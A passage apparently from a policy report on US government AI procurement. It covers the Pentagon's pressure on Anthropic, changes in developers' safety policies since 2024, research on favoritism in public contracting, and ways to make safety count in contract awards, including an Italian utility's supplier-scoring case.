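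#### Why the threat can matter more than the loss

Anthropic's losses would probably have been much larger if military contractors had obeyed Hegseth's first announcement and stopped all business with the company. Nearly half of its revenue in the first six months of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the Pentagon. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue.

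The government did not concede until March 24 that the announcement had no legal effect, according to S&P Global. By then 25 days had passed and more than 13 million people had read the post. The court's intervention limits the losses a developer should expect, but the threat can still cause some, because some customers will act before a judge does.

Developers decide whether to comply with a government demand before they know how much refusing will cost them. If a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue sees a 5% chance that refusing will cost it a tenth of its sales, its expected loss is $250 million, more than twice what the Pentagon's 2025 agreements could have paid in a year. A rational executive might give in to avoid that risk even if the contract were worth nothing.

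High fixed costs make the risk worse. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic must spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months. That is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Fried notes that many of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and have made no long-term commitment. A company in that position can't quickly cut its spending if a tenth of its customers leave.

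On the other hand, Anthropic refused, was punished and still had one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world. Other developers may conclude that they could survive a refusal too. They are most likely to be right if customers badly want their product. A company with a mediocre model would have less bargaining power, and its customers could quickly replace it.

The effect on average caution also depends on where lost customers go. On the Future of Life Institute's 4.3-point safety scale, moving 1% of the market from Anthropic to OpenAI would lower the average score by about 0.004. Moving the same share to xAI would lower the average by 0.020, five times as much. Since few agencies or companies have chosen xAI's Grok, the smaller figure is probably closer to what has happened.

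### How public buying changed other industries

Government purchasing has sometimes changed what suppliers sell to other customers. The best evidence comes from *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014), a study of green building rules in California. Some cities required their own new buildings, but not private ones, to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, which awards points for features such as efficient water use.

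Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 cities that adopted such a rule with 180 similar cities that didn't. They matched the cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. For each year that a city had the rule, private developers registered 2.1 more buildings for LEED certification, or about 30% of the average city's total for 2001 to 2008. In neighboring cities without a rule, the estimated increase was 12%.

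The rule probably worked by giving suppliers a guaranteed market. Because few architects knew the standard, clients had little reason to ask for it, which in turn gave architects and contractors little reason to learn it. The number of accredited professionals grew faster in cities with a rule. The effect was no stronger in greener cities, so it probably didn't come from making residents more aware of the standard.

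The 30% estimate is less certain than it appears. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after adoption, the increase was still statistically significant in neighboring cities but not in the adopting cities. They also warn against applying their results where the government buys only a small share of the product. Government accounts for about 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, far more than its share of Anthropic's revenue.

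The comparison with AI is better in another respect, because AI developers lack a common safety standard and a supply of independent testers, much as Californian builders once lacked architects who knew LEED. A government that paid for a particular kind of test could help create testing firms that private customers would then use too. This could work even if the government made up only a small share of the market, but nobody has shown that it would.

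GSA's purchases of cars with airbags in the 1980s are an older and more ambiguous case. GSA and NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, bought 5,000 Ford Tempos from the 1985 model year with driver's-side airbags. GSA later bought another 1,500, and the Defense Department bought 300 (Roberts, *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, 1989). The agencies wanted to show that airbags protected people without causing serious problems. *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (GAO, 1984) confirmed that NHTSA had the authority to run the project as research and to encourage other fleet owners to order such cars.

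By March 1989 the airbags in these Tempos and in 539 specially fitted police cars had inflated in 167 crashes, and no one in those crashes was severely or critically injured. Airbags had also gone off in two parked, empty cars, one a Tempo and one a police car, and the makers then changed both designs. This is an example of a public buyer discovering a fault and a supplier fixing it.

It is much less clear that GSA's purchase brought airbags to ordinary drivers. In July 1984 the transportation secretary ordered carmakers to install driver's airbags or automatic seat belts in all vehicles by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). Carmakers would have had to install one or the other even without GSA's purchase. Chrysler made driver's airbags standard on six car lines in 1988, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces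 Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988). It was slightly ahead of the deadline, perhaps because of competition with Ford, but the regulation is the simpler explanation. GSA's purchase may have mattered mostly because it made the regulation easier to defend.

In both cases, a government asked for more safety or better environmental performance. The same mechanism could reduce safety if the Pentagon's demand for models that rarely refuse requests led developers to develop tools and habits that they then used for their public models.

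### Changes in developers' policies since 2024

Developers have loosened several policies in this period. Most of the clearest examples concern usage restrictions.

In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. Favoritism by the Trump administration can't explain this change, because it came a year before Trump returned to office and 17 months before OpenAI's first Pentagon agreement. The prospect of government work probably explains at least part of it, since OpenAI was already helping a Pentagon research agency with cybersecurity. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI, but Google also signed a Pentagon agreement five months later. Either the expectation of military customers or worry about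 China would lead a company to make much the same change.

The Pentagon's influence is easier to see in the negotiations of 2025 and 2026, when Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on government use and OpenAI accepted the lawful-use term. Both companies adapted directly to that influence, but only for government customers.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This change is a response to competitors, and OpenAI's stated reason for it does not involve government purchasing.

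The timing of Anthropic's change makes it harder to interpret. In February 2026, the month of its dispute with the Pentagon, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave up a commitment to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace. Dropping the commitment would have been an odd way to please the Pentagon, which wanted concessions on weapons that Anthropic was refusing to make. Competition is the better explanation, though a company's stated reasons are weak evidence of its motives, and the political climate may have made the decision easier.

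Competition can also spread pressure from one developer to another. If a contract helped a careless developer release models sooner, OpenAI's framework would permit OpenAI to relax its own requirements in response. The contract could then make a company less cautious even if that company never wanted the contract. No developer is known to have weakened its safeguards for this reason, but a small contract could plausibly have a larger effect this way than its dollar value suggests.

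Government power can also push developers toward caution. During another standoff between Anthropic and the administration in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, according to Fortune (2026). He thought OpenAI would fear that a government order like the one Anthropic had received could cost it billions of dollars. That pressure comes from the government's power to restrict a product, which can affect all of a developer's customers at once.

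Anthropic's behavior after the ban is modest evidence that developers can resist pressure on safety practices. Weeks after losing its Pentagon business, it said it did not plan to release its Mythos model publicly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It committed $100 million to help selected companies use the model for defensive security work. Quartz notes that some observers suspected a marketing tactic, since talking up a model's dangers also advertises its abilities. Even so, the company limited access to its most capable product while fighting the government and preparing to sell shares.

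## Award rules that limit favoritism

Governments try to stop officials from steering contracts to friends by limiting officials' discretion, advertising contracts, shielding staff from politicians, and checking the paperwork afterwards. Nearly all of these safeguards have worked in some places, but several have backfired in others. For AI contracts, the most useful safeguards are probably review by career officials and published reasons for each award and any later change to it, because these can work even when only a few developers can do the job. Compulsory open auctions have more research behind them but suit AI contracts less well.

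### Limits on discretion

An open auction leaves officials little room to help a friend, since any firm can bid and the rules for choosing the winner are public. Many governments require auctions only for contracts above a certain value. When they change that value, researchers can compare similar contracts with and without the requirement.

In 2011, Hungary began letting agencies invite as few as three firms to bid on a contract they expected to be worth less than 25 million forints (about $90,000). *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017) examines about 51,000 non-construction contracts from 2009 to 2014. The share of contracts for which officials chose the bidders grew from about 3.5% to more than half.

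Agencies estimate a contract's value themselves, and after the reform many estimates landed just below the limit. Relative to the estimates, prices just below the limit were 9% higher than those just above it, and the winning firms were about 32% less productive. That comparison can overstate the harm from discretion, because the agencies keenest to avoid auctions had moved their contracts below the limit and might have bought badly anyway. Szucs corrected for this using contracts from before the reform and found that discretion raised prices by 8% and lowered the winners' productivity by 12%. A second method gave estimates of 6% and 10%.

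When a politically connected firm was bidding, agencies were willing to give up an extra 25 percentage points of the contract's value to avoid an auction. They bought less so that they could choose the supplier. In the published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), Szucs reports that discretion benefited firms connected to the national governing party.

The draft nevertheless puts the best limit at about 6 million forints rather than zero. When the limit is low, agencies that buy badly shrink their contracts to qualify, so they spend less public money.

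Italy raised a similar limit in the same year. Towns had mostly been able to negotiate with builders of their choice only on projects below €500,000, and the reform raised the limit to €1 million. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2018) compared 9,079 projects above and below the old limit, before and after the reform. Among the affected projects, the share awarded by negotiation rose by 16 percentage points. The share of winners with a current or former local politician among their owners or managers rose by 3.6 points, from an average of about 8%. If the reform changed the winners only by changing the procedure, replacing an auction with a negotiation raised the chance of a politically connected winner by more than 20 points (3.6 ÷ 0.16 = 22.5).

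The winners' productivity fell by about 9%. Both findings also appear in Baltrunaite and colleagues' published article of 2021.

The draft also reports that the number of bidders fell by 13, from an average of 42, but connected firms were no more common among the losers than before. Towns apparently invited an ordinary mix of firms and then picked connected ones from it, which a rule about invitations alone would not have prevented. Most of the effect came from towns with a higher risk of corruption, less educated officials and poorer records.

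Other studies of Italian public works report better results from discretion. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, found that when buyers could choose whom to invite, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the work turned out no worse and perhaps better. Baltrunaite and colleagues got broadly similar results when they looked at the same outcomes, such as cost overruns, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. A town can give more work to a politician's company and still get its road built on budget, even though a better firm has lost business it deserved.

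Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020), in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, used a confidential list of Italian firms and officials whom the authorities had investigated for corruption. A large increase in discretionary procedures during the 2000s led to a minimal increase in auctions won by those firms, though the true increase may be larger because investigators don't catch everyone. Discretion was associated with corruption only when officials invited fewer bidders than the rules required, or scored bids on discretionary criteria instead of comparing prices. These exceptions matter for AI because an agency choosing a model usually has few bidders and has to judge much more than price.

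#### What strict rules cost

American evidence suggests that strict rules can do more harm than good when most officials are honest. Federal officials can skip many of the usual procedures for contracts below a certain value. The government raised this limit from $100,000 to $150,000 in fiscal 2011. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2021) uses the change to compare the two sets of rules. Contracts under the full rules performed worse on every measure, including delays, cost overruns and terminations. The higher limit also led agencies to sign more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, worth $546 million, which suggests that the paperwork had been discouraging purchases altogether.

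Carril explains this with a model in which full rules stop waste by corrupt or inefficient officials but also cost money and keep good officials from choosing well. By its estimates, good officials run more than 82% of purchases, and complying with the full rules costs an average of $12,800 per contract. If the rules only added this cost and stopped waste in the other 18% of purchases, they would have to save about $71,000 on each badly run contract to break even (12,800 ÷ 0.18), which is nearly half the value of a $150,000 contract. Carril estimates that the best limit would be $345,000.

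The same calculation comes out differently for a $200 million AI agreement. Even if compliance cost a hundred times as much, the rules would have to save only about 3.6% of the value of each badly run agreement to justify that cost. Carril's results are therefore a good reason to exempt small AI subscriptions but not the largest agreements. The results also come from contracts of $50,000 to $300,000, so applying them to much larger ones is guesswork.

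A limit based on price also encourages evasion. Carril found a spike in contracts just below the American limit, and *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) reports a similar concentration among Czech construction contracts. A one-dollar AI deal also falls under any such limit, even if it determines which model a whole department gets used to. A limit based on the expected number of users, or on the full price after the trial period, would be harder to evade.

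US policy is moving toward more discretion. The rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation gives contracting officers as much freedom as possible, according to the Niskanen Center's *The Hidden Cost of Simplicity*. The think tank agrees that the rulebook badly needs trimming but warns that agencies could drift back to buying in many incompatible ways. Judging by the Hungarian and Italian evidence, this freedom should do little harm in well-run offices and more in offices where politicians already have strong influence.

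### Advertising and wider competition

Advertising a contract brings in firms that officials didn't invite, though officials can still favor a bidder. Italian law requires buyers to announce public works above a certain value in the regional gazette and two provincial newspapers. *Publicity requirements in public procurement* (Coviello and Mariniello, 2014) found that the requirement brought more bidders and bigger discounts. Winners were more often large firms or firms from outside the region. Delays and subcontracting did not increase.

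Advertising contracts had less favorable results at the Pentagon. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) compared defense awards on either side of the $25,000 threshold for advertising. Advertising raised the number of bids by about 60% and lowered prices by 6%, but it also raised the probability of a cost overrun by 7% and of a delay by 8%. These increases came mainly from services and other complex work, where a contract can't specify everything the buyer wants.

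Performance worsened because of the new bidders, not the stiffer competition itself. Firms that learned of a contract only from the advertisement had slightly lower costs, so they tended to win, but they were more likely to run over budget later. Firms that the buyer would have invited anyway performed about as well as before. The lowest price wins these auctions, so officials could not score a bidder lower because they distrusted it.

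Carril and colleagues suggest two reasons why this problem did not appear in Italy. Advertising there added about 3 bidders to an average of 36, a proportionally much smaller increase than at the Pentagon, where it added about 2 to an average of 3.5. The Italian auctions also excluded extremely low bids, which probably removed some of the firms most likely to run into trouble.

They conclude that the Pentagon should advertise almost all purchases of simple, fully specified products and few complex ones. They estimate this would save 1.5% of the cost, or $104 million a year. They also simulated letting each office decide whether to advertise. This worked best for purchases of medium complexity, but an office could use the same freedom to protect a favored supplier.

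An office chatbot is closer to the simple end of this range. Several companies sell one, staff can try them all, and an agency loses little by inviting every developer to compete. A system built into classified planning software is much more complex. Even there, open competition may be less risky than the Pentagon's experience with small contracts suggests, because buyers already know the handful of developers with leading models and don't have to choose the cheapest offer.

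Advertising a contract may also do little good in such a small market. If only four developers can do the job and they already know about it, an announcement brings in no new bidders. Publishing the reasons for a decision would be more useful. A one-page explanation for each of the Pentagon's 2025 AI awards would have let rivals and Congress see whether xAI had met the same standard as the other recipients, without attracting unqualified bidders.

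### Officials whom politicians can't easily pressure

How well award rules limit favoritism depends on the people who apply them. Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs (2023), in *Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting*, gave a risk score to about 440,000 federal contracts worth more than $180,000 each, awarded from 2004 to 2015. The score depends mostly on four warning signs: a single bid, no public notice, a noncompetitive procedure, and direct negotiation with chosen firms. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, but if campaign donations didn't affect awards, donors' contracts should show these signs no more often than those of other firms selling similar things to the same office.

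Donors showed them more often, though the effect was modest. An increase in donations from $1,000 to $5 million raised the score by 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores vary). The effect was about two and a half times as large in the most politicized agencies, the central offices of cabinet departments, as in the most independent commissions.

Fazekas and colleagues also examined a rule meant to prevent abuse. A senior official, usually a political appointee, must approve the lack of competition for any noncompetitive contract above $12.5 million. Contracts with firms that had donated to the president's party clustered just above this threshold, while contracts with other firms did not. Above the threshold, the average risk score fell by 0.09 standard deviations for other firms and hardly at all for donors.

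The apparent explanation is that appointees used their approval power to help donors. The pattern at a lower threshold of $650,000 makes this more convincing. Contracts at that threshold also need extra approval, but usually not from an appointee. Donors didn't cluster around it, and the risk scores of both groups fell above it.

The 0.09 drop is only weakly significant, and donors seem to choose which side of the $12.5 million line they land on, so the comparison can't show that the review caused the difference. The measure also covers only how firms won contracts, not the quality of their work. Still, the finding is a useful warning for AI purchasing, because a seemingly strict rule that sends large deals to the top of the Pentagon for approval could give the most political officials the final say.

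A scandal from the George W. Bush administration shows how appointees can influence government spending. As Fazekas and colleagues recount, a White House official briefed appointees at GSA and urged them to steer spending to districts where Republican members of Congress were at risk of losing their seats. Only one branch responded, the Public Buildings Service, where appointees held two of the three most senior posts. GSA is also the agency whose purchasing chief relayed the White House's wish to have Grok relisted.

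In *Careers, Connections, and Corruption Risks*, Charron, Dahlström and colleagues (2016) combined a survey of more than 18,000 public employees in 212 European regions with data on 1.4 million contracts. The risk of corruption was lower where employees said careers depended on merit rather than connections. They estimate that governments would save €13 billion to €20 billion a year if every region did as well as Baden-Württemberg in Germany.

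A survey like this can't prove that merit-based careers caused the difference, because regions differ in many other ways. But the mechanism is plausible. In Spain's Gürtel scandal, public employees testified that superiors had told them which contractor must win and threatened to fire them if they complained. Some worried that the favored firm's shoddy materials would cause a disaster, but they stayed silent to keep their jobs.

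A skilled bureaucracy still needs independence to limit favoritism. Romero (2025), in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Political Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that well-connected firms were more likely to win through less competitive procedures when the bureaucracy was more capable, because skilled staff know how to arrange this discreetly. Appointed leaders can also be worse than elected ones. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found in *Procurement with Manipulation* that Italian administrations led by appointees set contract values just below the level where limits on their discretion began, while those led by elected officials did not.

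Independent officials may also resist policies that voters chose. A sensible division of labor would let political leaders set the criteria in advance, including a lawful-use term if they want one, and leave career staff to apply them to each developer. A leader who wanted an exception for one company would have to request it in writing. The American study found that donations matter most in cabinet departments, and the Pentagon is one. The waiver board in the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy moves away from this division of labor.

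### Audits and public records

Auditors review purchases after the fact, so they have to deter favoritism through the fear of being caught. Brazil tested this with a randomized experiment, which is rare in this field. It temporarily raised some local governments' chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points a year. *Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) reports that the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points, and the share of money involved in corruption by about 10.

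*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found that audits in Chile perversely led officials to use fewer auctions. Fewer suppliers competed, and small, local and existing suppliers won more often. *Can Audits Backfire*, the Cato Institute's short account of the same research, adds that officials turned to direct contracts, although national rules favored auctions.

The officials were responding sensibly to the auditors. An auction involves more steps than a direct contract, so auditors made more than twice as many checks and found twice as many violations. If each check had a 2% chance of finding a mistake, an official would have a 33% chance of a bad mark after 20 checks and a 55% chance after 40. Even officials with nothing to hide had good reason to avoid auctions if they wanted a clean record.

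Audits don't always push officials in the direction they did in Chile. In Brazil, a higher risk of an audit reduced the use of restricted procedures, according to Zamboni and Litschig's 2013 draft. What auditors choose to check probably explains the difference.

An agency can buy an AI model through a full competition, a price list or a prototype agreement, and these leave very different amounts of documentation. If auditors examine only the competitions, officials will have one more reason to avoid holding them. Auditors could instead start with the least competitive awards and ask who proposed each developer, whether every developer took the same tests, and who approved any exceptions and why. They don't need to understand how AI models work to ask these questions.

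Public records let outsiders do some of the monitoring for favoritism. Fazekas and colleagues built their risk score from a public government spending website, and they recommend that governments monitor such indicators. A score would reveal little with only a handful of large AI awards, but journalists and rivals could still read the individual contracts.

Procurement records tend to be worst where they would be most useful. Baltrunaite and colleagues found that Italian towns published less about project outcomes when they had more discretion over awards. Fazekas and colleagues had less data on what happened after signing than on the award, and their risk score gives later changes almost no weight. Yet researchers studying US contracts have found that connected firms gain much of their advantage through renegotiation. Publishing every change to a large AI agreement, with its price and the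 reason for it, would fill part of this gap. The Pentagon could withhold military details and still disclose whether it had raised the maximum value of a developer's agreement or dropped a required test.

### Donation rules

A ban on donations is meant to prevent political connections from forming. Federal law forbids companies that hold or are negotiating federal contracts to give money to candidates, parties or political committees, including super PACs. The ban doesn't cover personal donations by executives and shareholders, so OpenAI's president could give $25 million to MAGA Inc. even though OpenAI, as a contractor, could not have.

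This gap is large because the biggest donations seem to matter most. Fazekas and colleagues counted donations by a company's employees, and large sums usually came from top executives. Donations began to raise the risk score only above about $11,400, and the clearest effects came from totals in the millions. The data cover gifts to candidates and parties, so they don't measure the effect of gifts to super PACs. Fazekas and colleagues also mention a $300 million contract to help rebuild Puerto Rico's electricity grid, which went to a company with two full-time employees whose owner had donated to Trump's campaign.

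A wider ban on political donations might not work. Lithuania banned corporate donations, and Fazekas and colleagues cite earlier work by Fazekas and Cingolani as evidence that such reforms can be ineffective. A ban on personal donations would also restrict individuals' political rights, and US courts have been skeptical of much milder limits. Musk's closeness to the administration also rested on much more than donations.

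Requiring bidders to disclose their political spending is a milder option, but US law obstructs it. The 2018 federal budget bill barred agencies from making such disclosure a condition of submitting an offer. Fazekas and colleagues suspect that legislators wanted to hide the link between donations and contracts. A more innocent argument for the bar is that officials who don't know whom a bidder supports can't reward or punish it for that support. This argument is weak for the leading AI developers, because the news covers their largest gifts. Disclosing the spending only to an auditor, and not to the officials choosing a supplier, would avoid most of the risk.

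In the same data, large donations to the party out of power had no clear effect on how a firm won its contracts, which is some evidence that officials did not punish firms for supporting their opponents. About half of the donor firms gave roughly equal amounts to both parties, perhaps as insurance. But the score covers only firms that won contracts, so it would miss a company that officials shut out completely.

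### Protests and limits on security exclusions

A losing bidder can challenge an award through a bid protest. Protests are useful because competitors can often spot a rigged requirement sooner than auditors can. But protests can also delay a purchase for months, and a company may file one mainly to hold up a rival.

Agencies often sign a broad agreement and then place orders under it. Firms can protest civilian agencies' orders above $10 million, and the White House budget office has proposed raising this threshold to $35 million, which is already the Pentagon's. *OMB Proposes Procurement Law Changes to Support Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a law firm's summary, says that the Government Accountability Office would remain the only body to decide such protests. Under the higher threshold, a civilian agency could place a $30 million order for one developer's model, and rival developers could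 not protest it.

Bid protests already give AI developers only weak protection against favoritism. A company has to learn of the award, have a right to object, and be willing to challenge an agency whose business it still wants. The four developers in the Pentagon's 2025 round had no loss to protest. If the Pentagon later gave one of them classified access sooner or on easier terms, it might do so without making an award that the others could challenge.

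Exclusion is a different problem because it can take away business that a supplier won fairly. CCIA, the trade association that backed Anthropic, argues that the appeals court's ruling turned a law against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". CCIA has an interest in saying this because it represents companies that might be excluded next. But its worry is reasonable, since the threat of exclusion gives officials far more leverage in a contract dispute than the right to buy elsewhere does.

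Congress could require proof of hostile intent, which the dissenting judge thought the law already required. That would protect honest suppliers but make it harder to remove a dangerous product quickly, because intelligence agencies can rarely prove what a foreign company intends. Congress could instead adopt a narrower rule that a restriction the supplier disclosed before signing can't by itself justify an exclusion. The government could still decline the contract or forbid the product in a particular weapon, but it couldn't use a security law to punish the supplier for refusing its terms.

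In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon's negotiator also wrote the risk assessment. A statute could make an exclusion invalid unless someone outside the negotiation signs the assessment. It could also require officials to state which milder measures they tried, and could end the exclusion after a year unless they justify it again. An emergency exception would be necessary, but it should expire within weeks. These rules would not stop a determined administration, but they would give a judge something more definite to examine than whether officials seemed sincere.

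### What prototype agreements and classified work leave open

Many of these safeguards are meant for ordinary contracts, with a public notice, several bids and losing bidders who can complain, but the Pentagon has bought much of its AI in other ways.

A prototype agreement can lead to production without a new competition, so an official who helps a friend at the pitch stage may also decide who gets the larger production deal. The best time for an independent check is before the prototype award, even though the sums still look small then.

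Secrecy also protects favoritism at steps other than the scoring of bids. Outsiders can't read a classified specification, so they can't tell whether someone wrote it to fit one product. Only developers with the right clearances can compete, which makes the clearance itself valuable. Rules about scoring bids don't cover the decision to approve Grok for classified systems, because officials only had to admit it, not judge it better than other products. Inspectors general and congressional committees can see classified files, so they are the obvious bodies to check whether every developer passed the same tests before getting access.

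The table shows which step each safeguard mainly protects and what is left of it under these two routes.

| Safeguard | Step it mainly protects | Under prototype agreements | In classified awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open auctions | Invitation, scoring | Largely absent; offices can choose from short pitches | Limited to developers with clearances |
| Advertising | Invitation | Depends on how widely the office asks for pitches | Little or no public notice |
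| Published reasons | Specification, scoring | Possible, but the 2025 awards came without them | Possible only in outline |
| Career officials who decide | Specification, scoring | Possible, though Pentagon leaders must approve the largest deals | Possible if the officials have clearances |
| Audits | Scoring, contract changes | Weakened by poor records of follow-on production | Possible for inspectors with clearances |
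| Public records of changes | Contract changes | Patchy | Mostly secret |
| Donation rules | No single step; they aim at the connection | Executives' own gifts escape them | Executives' own gifts escape them |
| Bid protests | Specification, scoring | Mostly outside GAO's jurisdiction | Rivals may not know there is anything to protest |
| Limits on security exclusions | Exclusion | As weak as for ordinary contracts | Weaker still, because judges defer to secret assessments |

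## Ways to make safety count in the award

A fair contest rewards caution only if the buyer considers safety when awarding the contract. If officials compare only price and capability, a developer that pays for extra testing or delays a release to fix a fault looks expensive and late, and can lose to a careless rival. Developers would then have a commercial reason to cut back on safety even if every safeguard against favoritism worked as intended.

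A government buyer that wants safety to count in the award can set a minimum safety standard, give bids points for safety, check suppliers' records, pay for independent tests, or divide its purchases among several developers. Officials can manipulate each of these methods to help a developer they favor, though some are harder to manipulate than others.

### Floors and scores

With a safety floor, a bid must meet a minimum safety requirement before the agency compares bids on price and quality. An agency might require that outside experts have tried to get dangerous help from the model and that the developer has fixed the problems they found. A developer that falls short is excluded, however good its price. With a scored criterion, the agency adds points for safety to the points for other criteria, so a developer can make up for weak safety with high scores on the others.

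Suppose an agency gives up to 40 points for technical merit, 30 for price and 30 for safety. Firm X has political connections and a slightly better and cheaper model, while firm Y is more careful.

| Weights (technical, price, safety) | Firm | Technical | Price | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 30 | X | 32 | 25 | 10 | 67 |
| 40, 30, 30 | Y | 30 | 20 | 27 | 77 |
| 60, 30, 10 | X | 48 | 25 | 3.3 | 76.3 |
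| 60, 30, 10 | Y | 45 | 20 | 9 | 74 |

With the first set of weights, Y wins by ten points. An official who wanted to help X could inflate its technical mark, but even a perfect 40 would raise its total only to 75. Changing the weights before the bids arrive would help X more. If technical merit counts for 60 points and safety for 10, X wins by 76.3 to 74, even with honest marks. With price fixed at 30 points, X wins once safety is worth less than about 14. The weights alone would not prove favoritism, because US agencies choose their own non-price factors and may want the most capable model.

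A minimum safety score is harder to get around. If the agency requires half of the available safety marks, X fails under either weighting, since it earned only a third of them. But someone outside the buying office has to score safety. An official who controlled that score could raise X's from 10 to 15 out of 30, which might pass for an honest difference of opinion. X would then meet the minimum and win under the second weighting by 78 to 74.

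A floor alone gives developers no reason to exceed the minimum. Firm Y's safety mark could fall from 27 to 15 and the firm would still qualify. If the agency also scores safety, Y would lose 12 points under the first weighting. An agency that wants to keep out the worst developers and reward the best ones therefore needs both a floor and a safety score.

### An Italian utility counts its suppliers' safety record

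The best evidence that suppliers respond to such rules comes from Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water around Rome and belongs at least partly to the city. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) describes how Acea hires contractors to maintain its power grid, which is dangerous work. Acea had been choosing them by price alone. Its contracts included penalties for poor work, but it never enforced them because Italian courts were too slow.

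In 2007, after fatal accidents, Acea changed how it inspected work sites. Its engineers had been writing a memo after each visit, but from October 16 they used tablets to mark a fixed list of 136 items as pass, fail or impossible to inspect. The list covered site safety, materials, machinery and the workers' legal status. To make bribery and biased marking harder, Acea randomly chose the sites to inspect each week and the three auditors on each team, who came from a pool of about 12.

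At first, Acea didn't tell its suppliers why it had changed the inspections. On December 20 it announced that the results would count in future awards, and it explained the system at four more meetings over the next 13 months. The two months before the announcement show how suppliers behaved when they didn't know the results would count.

The planned formula was:

score = 0.75 × discount + 0.25 × reputation index

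The discount is the fraction by which a bid undercuts Acea's published maximum price. The reputation index is the share of inspected items that the supplier passed in the previous 12 months, with important items weighted more heavily. A supplier with an index of 0.9 would gain 0.075 points over one with 0.6 (0.25 × 0.3), and the less careful supplier would need an extra discount of 10 percentage points to match it (0.075 ÷ 0.75). On a job with a maximum price of €500,000, the more careful supplier could charge €50,000 more and still tie.

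#### The change in compliance

Before the announcement, suppliers passed about 25% of the inspected items. They were passing more than 80% by the time Acea held its first auction under the new formula in 2010, and the rate then settled at about 90% until the data end in 2017. For items on site safety, the average pass rate was 31% before the announcement, 75% between the announcement and that auction, 92% while the formula was in use, and 96% afterwards.

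Most of the improvement came while Acea was still awarding contracts on price alone, because suppliers expected their record to matter later. Nearly all active suppliers improved, so the gains came much more from firms changing their behavior than from weaker firms dropping out. Some firms did stop bidding, but they left gradually, and they differed from the firms that stayed in much the same ways as at Turin's utility, which had no such reform.

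Suppliers improved most on the items that carried the most weight, but they don't seem to have neglected work that wasn't inspected. Blackouts on Acea's power grid became rarer and shorter than at other Italian utilities, although they were not on the checklist. Acea's water business, which the reform left out, did no better than other water companies.

#### The effect on prices

Acea did not clearly pay more for better work. In the months after the announcement, winning discounts grew by 6 to 7 percent of the maximum price, probably because firms needed current contracts to earn good marks. The discounts fell back once most firms had a good record, then grew again when Acea began using the formula.

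Discounts at other utilities were also growing by then, so Andreyanov and colleagues used a model of bidding to estimate what price-only auctions would have cost at the same time. The average winning discount would have been 27.0% instead of 26.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The formula favored suppliers with somewhat higher costs, but it also made careful, expensive firms compete more closely with careless, cheap ones, which cut the winner's profit by about 12% and offset much of the extra cost.

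They value the reduction in blackouts at €6.6 million a year. (They give the reduction as 43 hours per customer, but their total is consistent only with 43 minutes.) Even on their most pessimistic assumption about prices, the reform cost €2.2 million a year, so its benefits probably exceeded its cost.

Their separate estimate of €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year for safety is much less convincing. It relies on an old rule of thumb of one fatal accident per 200,000 to 300,000 small lapses, which implies that the reform prevented 0.54 to 0.82 fatal accidents a year. Yet a search of local newspapers found only four deaths on Acea's jobs in 15 years, or about 0.27 a year. Newspapers may have missed some, but the reform can't have prevented more deaths than would have happened without it. The number of lives saved is therefore mostly a guess, although the increase in safe behavior is well documented.

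#### Why Acea dropped the formula, and what carries over

Acea used the formula for only 35 auctions and abandoned it in 2011 after suppliers complained and its staff disagreed about whether it was legal. Compliance stayed high, perhaps because firms had already bought better equipment. But the audits also continued, and inspectors gained the power to stop work when they found serious problems. That power may have done as much as the promise of future contracts to keep compliance high in the long run.

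AI developers would probably respond less strongly than Acea's contractors. Acea was the largest buyer in its market, while Anthropic gets less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts. Many of the failures on Acea's sites, such as missing helmets or warning signs, were also cheap to fix. A developer could start reporting incidents promptly within weeks, but protecting a model against theft by a foreign intelligence service would take much more work, and a small advantage in bidding for a federal contract might not justify the expense.

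### Records, outside tests and second suppliers

US agencies already keep records of how contractors perform. Since a 1994 law, they have shared these records and used them in later awards. For an AI developer, the record could include how quickly it reported incidents and whether it warned agencies before weakening a safeguard. An agency can check this evidence more easily than a promise in a bid.

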